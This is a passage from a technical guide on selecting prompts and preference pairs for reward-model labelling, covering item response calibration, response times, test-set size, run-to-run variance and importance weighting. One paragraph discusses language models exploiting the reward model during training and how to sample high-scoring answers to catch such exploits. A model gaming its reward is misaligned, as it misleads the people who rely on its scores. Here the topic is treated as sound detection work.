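Because of the factor of 2, a gap of 1 here corresponds to a gap of 2 in the Bradley-Terry formula used elsewhere. Choices barely distinguish a gap of 3 from a gap of 5, but the average time is 40% shorter at 5. Sawarni and colleagues prove that, for linear rewards, the error from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while their method's error does not. They tested the method on synthetic and partly synthetic data, including images.

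Response times are harder to interpret for text because reading takes time. A judge may need five minutes to check two long proofs and still have no doubt about which is right. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by comparing times only within similar groups, such as decisions by the same annotator, and using only the order of the times. With simulated response times, the method needed 61% to 83% as much data to match ordinary Bradley-Terry training.

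The version of Kaufmann and colleagues' method that used annotators' real response times performed poorly on MultiPref, a set of human preferences between language model responses. The annotators also had to explain their choices and rate the strength of their preferences, which probably obscured how long they took to decide. Asking them directly whether a preference was slight or clear raised the score on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 points, which could be due to chance.

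Agreement among annotators worked better. It raised the score by 3.0 points and matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs. But it required four annotations per pair, so a developer who would otherwise collect one label per pair would need 2.8 times as many labels, even with fewer pairs. Response times and agreement are available only after people have judged a pair, so they can help choose among labelled pairs or check a reward model, but they can't help decide which new pairs to label.

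#### A small set of trusted labels

As with AI judges, a small set of trusted labels can reveal errors that all the available reward models share. The developer should draw the sample from the whole range of scores, because labels from the middle alone wouldn't show how error rates differ between the extremes. If people judged 100 pairs from the tenth with the largest gaps and 100 from the tenth with the smallest, the developer could easily distinguish the error rates of 2.5% and 47.5% in the numerical example.

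To test whether mean reward measures difficulty, a developer could have people grade answers to a random sample of prompts, then correlate each prompt's share of acceptable answers with its mean reward. With 200 prompts, a correlation near zero would have a standard error of about 0.07, which is small enough to distinguish between a useful measure of difficulty, a weak one and one that doesn't work at all.

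The sample should also include answers to prompts that the language model seems to have mastered. If 20% of high-scoring answers exploit the reward model, a random sample of 20 has a 99% chance of containing at least one. If only 5% do, the chance is 64%, and the developer would need to check 59 answers for a 95% chance of finding one. These checks have to continue during training, because a language model may discover new exploits after passing an earlier check.

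## Testing whether the selection helped

Suppose a developer has 10,000 prompts and $20,000, enough for people to label 2,000 response pairs at $10 each. The labels will train a reward model, and the developer can choose the prompts at random or by difficulty and discrimination. To estimate difficulty and discrimination, the developer has 20 language models answer every prompt once and an AI judge mark each answer as acceptable or not. The developer then fits a two-parameter item response model to these marks, with prompts as the items, and calculates each prompt's Fisher information at the ability of the language model to be trained. The developer is only guessing that prompts which separate language models well also yield labels that are more useful for training a reward model.

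Buying 2,000 labels for every rule under test would cost several times the budget. The developer can avoid this by first testing the rules on a public dataset that already has human labels. For each rule, the developer hides the labels, uses the rule to choose 2,000 pairs from a pool of 10,000, then reveals only those pairs' labels and trains a reward model on them. The choice can depend on the prompts, the responses and the AI judge's marks, but not on the hidden labels, because the real project will not have labels when it chooses pairs.

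### What to fix in advance

Before the rehearsal, the developer should write down the outcome (accuracy on random held-out pairs that people labelled), the smallest gain worth having (here 2 points), the number of training runs and every setting of the selection rules. Any tuning should use separate pairs and allow as many attempts for random selection as for the other rules.

It also helps to decide what range of differences would count as no useful effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) sets this range beforehand and includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. With bounds of ±2 points, a confidence interval from −1.1 to 1.7 would show that any difference is too small to matter, while an interval from −3 to 5 would be inconclusive.

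The comparison needs these contrasts:

| Contrast | What a gain would show |
|---|---|
| Difficulty with discrimination, against random | The whole method helps |
| Difficulty only, against random | Avoiding prompts that are too easy or too hard helps |
| Difficulty with discrimination, against difficulty only | Discrimination adds something |
| Large gap, against random | An existing reward model's scores are enough |
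| Random, against a second random draw | Nothing, since any difference is noise |

The difficulty-only group should use the same response matrix with every discrimination parameter a fixed at 1, so that it differs from the full method only in discrimination. The reward model used to measure the gaps should not be used in the evaluation. If a selection rule chooses mostly mathematics prompts, the developer also needs a randomly sampled group with the same mix of topics to test whether the mix alone explains the gain.

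With four contrasts, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is nearly one in five. The simplest protection is to name the first contrast as the main one and use the others to explain its result.

### How many test pairs

Give each test pair a score of +1 if only reward model A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 otherwise. If the two models differ in correctness on 10% of pairs, the variance of this score is about 0.10. On 1,000 pairs, the standard error of the accuracy difference is √(0.10/1,000), or 1 point. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of test questions, which here becomes

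n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.10/0.02² ≈ 2,000.

The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, the 0.84 sets the power (the chance of detecting a real gain of this size) at 80%, and 0.02 is the gain. Other cases follow in the same way:

| Pairs on which the models differ | To detect 4 points | To detect 2 points | To detect 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 250 | 1,000 | 3,900 |
| 10% | 500 | 2,000 | 7,800 |
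| 20% | 1,000 | 3,900 | 15,700 |

Testing each reward model on a different set of pairs would be wasteful, because detecting a 2-point gain at an accuracy of about 75% would take 7,400 pairs per model.

On new prompts, the developer can avoid paying for most of the labels. If both reward models choose the same response, they are both right or both wrong, so the pair doesn't affect the difference in their accuracy. People need to judge only the pairs on which the models choose differently, about 200 out of 2,000. This gives the difference in accuracy but not each model's accuracy, and the number of pairs to label grows as more models are compared.

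The formula assumes that pairs are independent. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated under this assumption. The safest approach is to use one pair per test prompt and to keep prompts written from the same template together, either all in the training data or all in the test set.

### Variation between training runs

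Training the same reward model twice on the same labels gives two different accuracies, because the starting weights and the order of the data vary. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) measured this variation by repeating one recipe with different random seeds, and found it was roughly twice as large as the error bar usually quoted. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared two reinforcement learning objectives over three runs each, and the results differed more between runs than between objectives. The effect looked statistically significant in each run, but under one objective its sign changed from run to run.

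If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of s, and each group has k runs, the variance of the difference between two groups is roughly

0.10/n + 2s²/k.

With s = 1 point and 2,000 test pairs, this gives:

| Runs per group | Standard error | Gain detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 points | 4.4 points |
| 3 | 1.1 points | 3.0 points |
| 8 | 0.9 points | 2.4 points |

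An experiment with one run per group could not reliably detect a gain below 4 points, even with an unlimited test set. Using eight runs per group and 4,000 test pairs lowers the smallest detectable gain to 2 points.

These figures are slightly optimistic because a few runs give only a rough estimate of s. For example, *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports gains of 3.2, 3.7 and 2.5 points from three pairs of runs. The correct 95% interval for the average gain is 1.6 to 4.7 points, whereas the usual multiplier of 1.96 would give 2.5 to 3.8.

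Repeated runs on one test set do not replace a large test set, because they miss the noise from having drawn those particular questions (Wang, 2025, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*). Changing only the seed is also not enough. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found that data sampling, starting weights and the choice of settings all shift results markedly. Each repetition of the rehearsal should therefore draw a new pool of prompts and apply the rules again.

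Accuracy on familiar data can also hide differences between reward models. The 25 reward models trained for *Helping or Herding?* (2023) were almost equally accurate on data like their training set but diverged on other data. A second test on prompts from another source is therefore worthwhile.

### Why selected pairs make a bad test set

Suppose a fifth of all pairs are hard, and a reward model is right on 60% of the hard pairs and 85% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is then 80%. If four fifths of the selected pairs are hard, its accuracy on the selection is only 65%. Testing each group on its own selection would be even worse, because the large-gap group would be tested on the easiest pairs.

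Weighting the pairs can correct the estimate. Hard pairs are four times too common in the selection and the others are four times too rare, so hard pairs get a weight of 0.25 and the others get a weight of 4. The weighted accuracy is 80% again, but it depends heavily on a few pairs, so it is only about as precise as an estimate from a third as many randomly chosen pairs.

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derive weights for the usual case, in which a rule picks items one at a time without putting them back. For the m-th of M picks from a pool of N, the weight is

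v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1),

where q is the probability with which the rule picked that item. Uniform random choice makes every weight 1. The weighted average loss is then an unbiased estimate of the average over the whole pool, provided that every remaining item always has some chance of selection. A rule that simply takes the highest scores gives most prompts no chance at all, and no weighting can make up for that.

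Farquhar and colleagues suggest picking at random with a small fixed probability and following the rule otherwise. If a developer makes a fifth of 1,900 picks at random, the weights are between 0 and 0.2 for the pairs the rule chose and between 4.2 and 5 for the random ones. The weighted estimate is then about as precise as one from the 380 random labels alone. Rules whose probabilities change gradually from one comparison to the next waste fewer labels. For example, *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) samples comparisons in proportion to the estimated variance of the answer.

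Selecting test items deliberately can make a test more precise. According to *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026), the weighted estimate has lower variance than one from random sampling if each item's chance of being picked is proportional to the model's loss on it. In practice, that loss has to be predicted with another model.

### When selection biases the reward model

Selection directly distorts the test score, but it doesn't necessarily distort the reward model. Ordinary, unweighted training still converges to the judge's true preferences if the model can represent them and the selection rule uses only prompts, responses and earlier labels. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that unweighted training is also more efficient than weighted training in this case.

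Selecting pairs can change what a reward model learns when the model has the wrong form. Suppose a judge's true reward is 0 for a response of 100 words, 2 for 200 words and 1 for 300 words, but the reward model can only add or subtract a fixed amount per 100 words. Half the pairs compare 100 words with 200, and the other half compare 200 with 300. Trained on a random sample of these pairs, the model learns to add 0.30 per 100 words. A rule that selects pairs with small reward gaps will choose more of the second kind. If they make up 80% of the selected pairs, the model learns to subtract 0.44 per 100 words, and collecting more labels in the same way will not correct this.

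In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in public rankings of language models. When human preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model, different ways of choosing comparisons can produce different rankings, even with unlimited data. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) found in simulations that active learning did worse relative to random questions as people's preferences departed further from what the model could represent.

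Selecting data in a way that depends on the label causes bias even when the model has the right form. Suppose 70% of people prefer response A, and a cleaning step drops half of the labels for B because an AI judge disagrees with them. Of the remaining labels, 82% favour A, and the fitted reward gap rises from 0.85 to 1.54. Doubling the weight of the remaining labels for B would correct this, but no reweighting could if the step had dropped all of them.

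#### What weighting repairs and costs

Importance weighting multiplies each training example's loss by how common such examples are in the target population relative to the training data. In the example about length, weights of 2.5 and 0.625 restore the answer of 0.30. The weighting increases variance, and its benefit for neural networks is uncertain.

Farquhar and colleagues found that their weights improved linear regression but slightly worsened neural networks that classified images. They attribute this to two errors that partly cancel. An overfitted network looks better on its training data than it really is, while selecting hard examples makes it look worse. By this reasoning, weights are more likely to help a reward model when only its final layer is trained, on fixed features, than when every layer is trained.

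Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that the effect of importance weights fades once a deep network has trained long enough to separate its training examples. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) reports that the weights keep their effect with a different kind of loss function, which developers seldom use for reward models.

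The closest test on preference data is in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025), which corrects a different mismatch. It reweights old labels to match the responses a language model writes after some reinforcement learning. On a summarisation task, two rounds of correction raised a small model's win rate from 63% to 74%, as judged by another reward model. But the raw weights varied so much that Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power of 0.001, which turns a ratio of a million into 1.014. Part of the gain also came from moving the reference point of the Kullback-Leibler penalty. In a single-run comparison, making that change without retraining the reward model raised the win rate from 60% to 68%, while the full method reached 72%.

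For the hypothetical project, the safest course is to record every selection probability and weight selected pairs whenever an evaluation includes them. The developer can train with and without weights and keep the version that does better on randomly chosen held-out pairs.

### Counting all the costs

Calibration takes 200,000 answers. At half a cent each, including the AI judge's mark, they cost $1,000, the price of 100 labels. A comparison at equal cost is therefore between 1,900 labels on selected prompts and 2,000 on random ones. Large-gap selection needs two responses and two scores for each of the 10,000 prompts, while random selection needs responses only for the 2,000 prompts that people will judge. Selection also makes annotators wait while the rule runs, which took considerable time in the online DPO tests, and may require later recalibration.

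Suppose the rehearsal, with eight runs per group and 4,000 test pairs, gives these invented results for 2,000 labels each. All differences have a margin of about 1.4 points:

| Group | Accuracy | Difference from random |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 70.0% | |
| Large gap | 70.9% | +0.9 |
| Difficulty only | 72.1% | +2.1 |
| Difficulty with discrimination | 72.4% | +2.4 |

The full method beats choosing prompts at random, but its advantage over choosing by difficulty alone is 0.3 points, with an interval from −1.1 to 1.7. By the bounds fixed in advance, discrimination adds no useful improvement. It therefore makes sense to choose by difficulty alone, perhaps with fewer than 20 language models next time.

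The price of a label can reverse this decision. At $1 each, 2,000 labels would cost $2,000, and calibration would use half of that budget. If random choice scores 67.5% with 1,000 labels, a gain of 2.1 points would not make up for the thousand labels lost. Yin and Rush (2024) reached a similar conclusion for ordinary fine-tuning in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*. Once they counted the computation for selection, many powerful methods were almost never the best use of the budget. Calibrating a public pool of 20,000 prompts for the rehearsal costs another $2,000, which makes sense if labels are expensive or the developer will use the rule many times.

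### Labelling in batches

The developer now buys the 1,900 labels in five batches of 380, with 304 prompts chosen by difficulty and 76 at random. They test the current reward model on each batch's 76 random pairs before training it on the whole batch. The standard error of the measured accuracy is about 5 percentage points per batch and 2 over all five, which is small enough to detect a large drop but too large to confirm a small gain.

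The random share should not shrink to zero, even when the selection rule seems to be working. Sargent and colleagues prove that if the chance of picking a comparison approaches zero, no well-behaved estimate of its outcome can keep improving at the usual rate as data is added. A good AI judge reduces how much random sampling is needed, and in their simulations this cut evaluation costs by up to 53%. But it cannot replace random sampling entirely as long as people's answers are noisy.

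Random sampling alone can leave rare topics with too few labels. If 100 of the 10,000 prompts concern drug overdoses, about four of the 380 random labels will cover them, and the difficulty rule may add none. The developer can set a minimum, say 50 labels, for each topic that matters. The test set also needs extra pairs on these topics. A random test set of 2,000 pairs would include about 20 on overdoses, giving a standard error of about 9 points for that topic. With 400 such pairs, it would be about 2 points. The developer can then give the overdose pairs a total weight of 1% in the overall average.

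A large-gap rule favours pairs on which nearly everyone would agree, so it tends to leave out questions on which groups such as older and younger users disagree. Measuring accuracy separately against each group's own labels would reveal a loss that the overall average hides.

The developer should also set the conditions for stopping before the first batch. These signs would justify a return to random choice:

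- Accuracy on the random pairs falls over two batches in a row, by more than the noise allows.
- A reward model's score or an AI judge's win rate rises while human judgements or general benchmarks get worse, as Oh and colleagues saw with a weak judge.
- Two people who label the same pair agree much less often on the chosen pairs than on the random ones, which suggests that the rule is finding ambiguity.
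- The chosen prompts come increasingly from one topic or template.
- Anchor items show that the difficulty estimates no longer predict success.
- The cost of selection per label exceeds the saving measured in the rehearsal.

A single warning sign may have a harmless cause. For example, annotators tend to disagree somewhat more on hard prompts. The cheapest way to check whether the selection is causing the problem is to choose the whole next batch at random and see if it goes away. The labels already bought remain useful, and the developer can reweight them later using the recorded selection probabilities.
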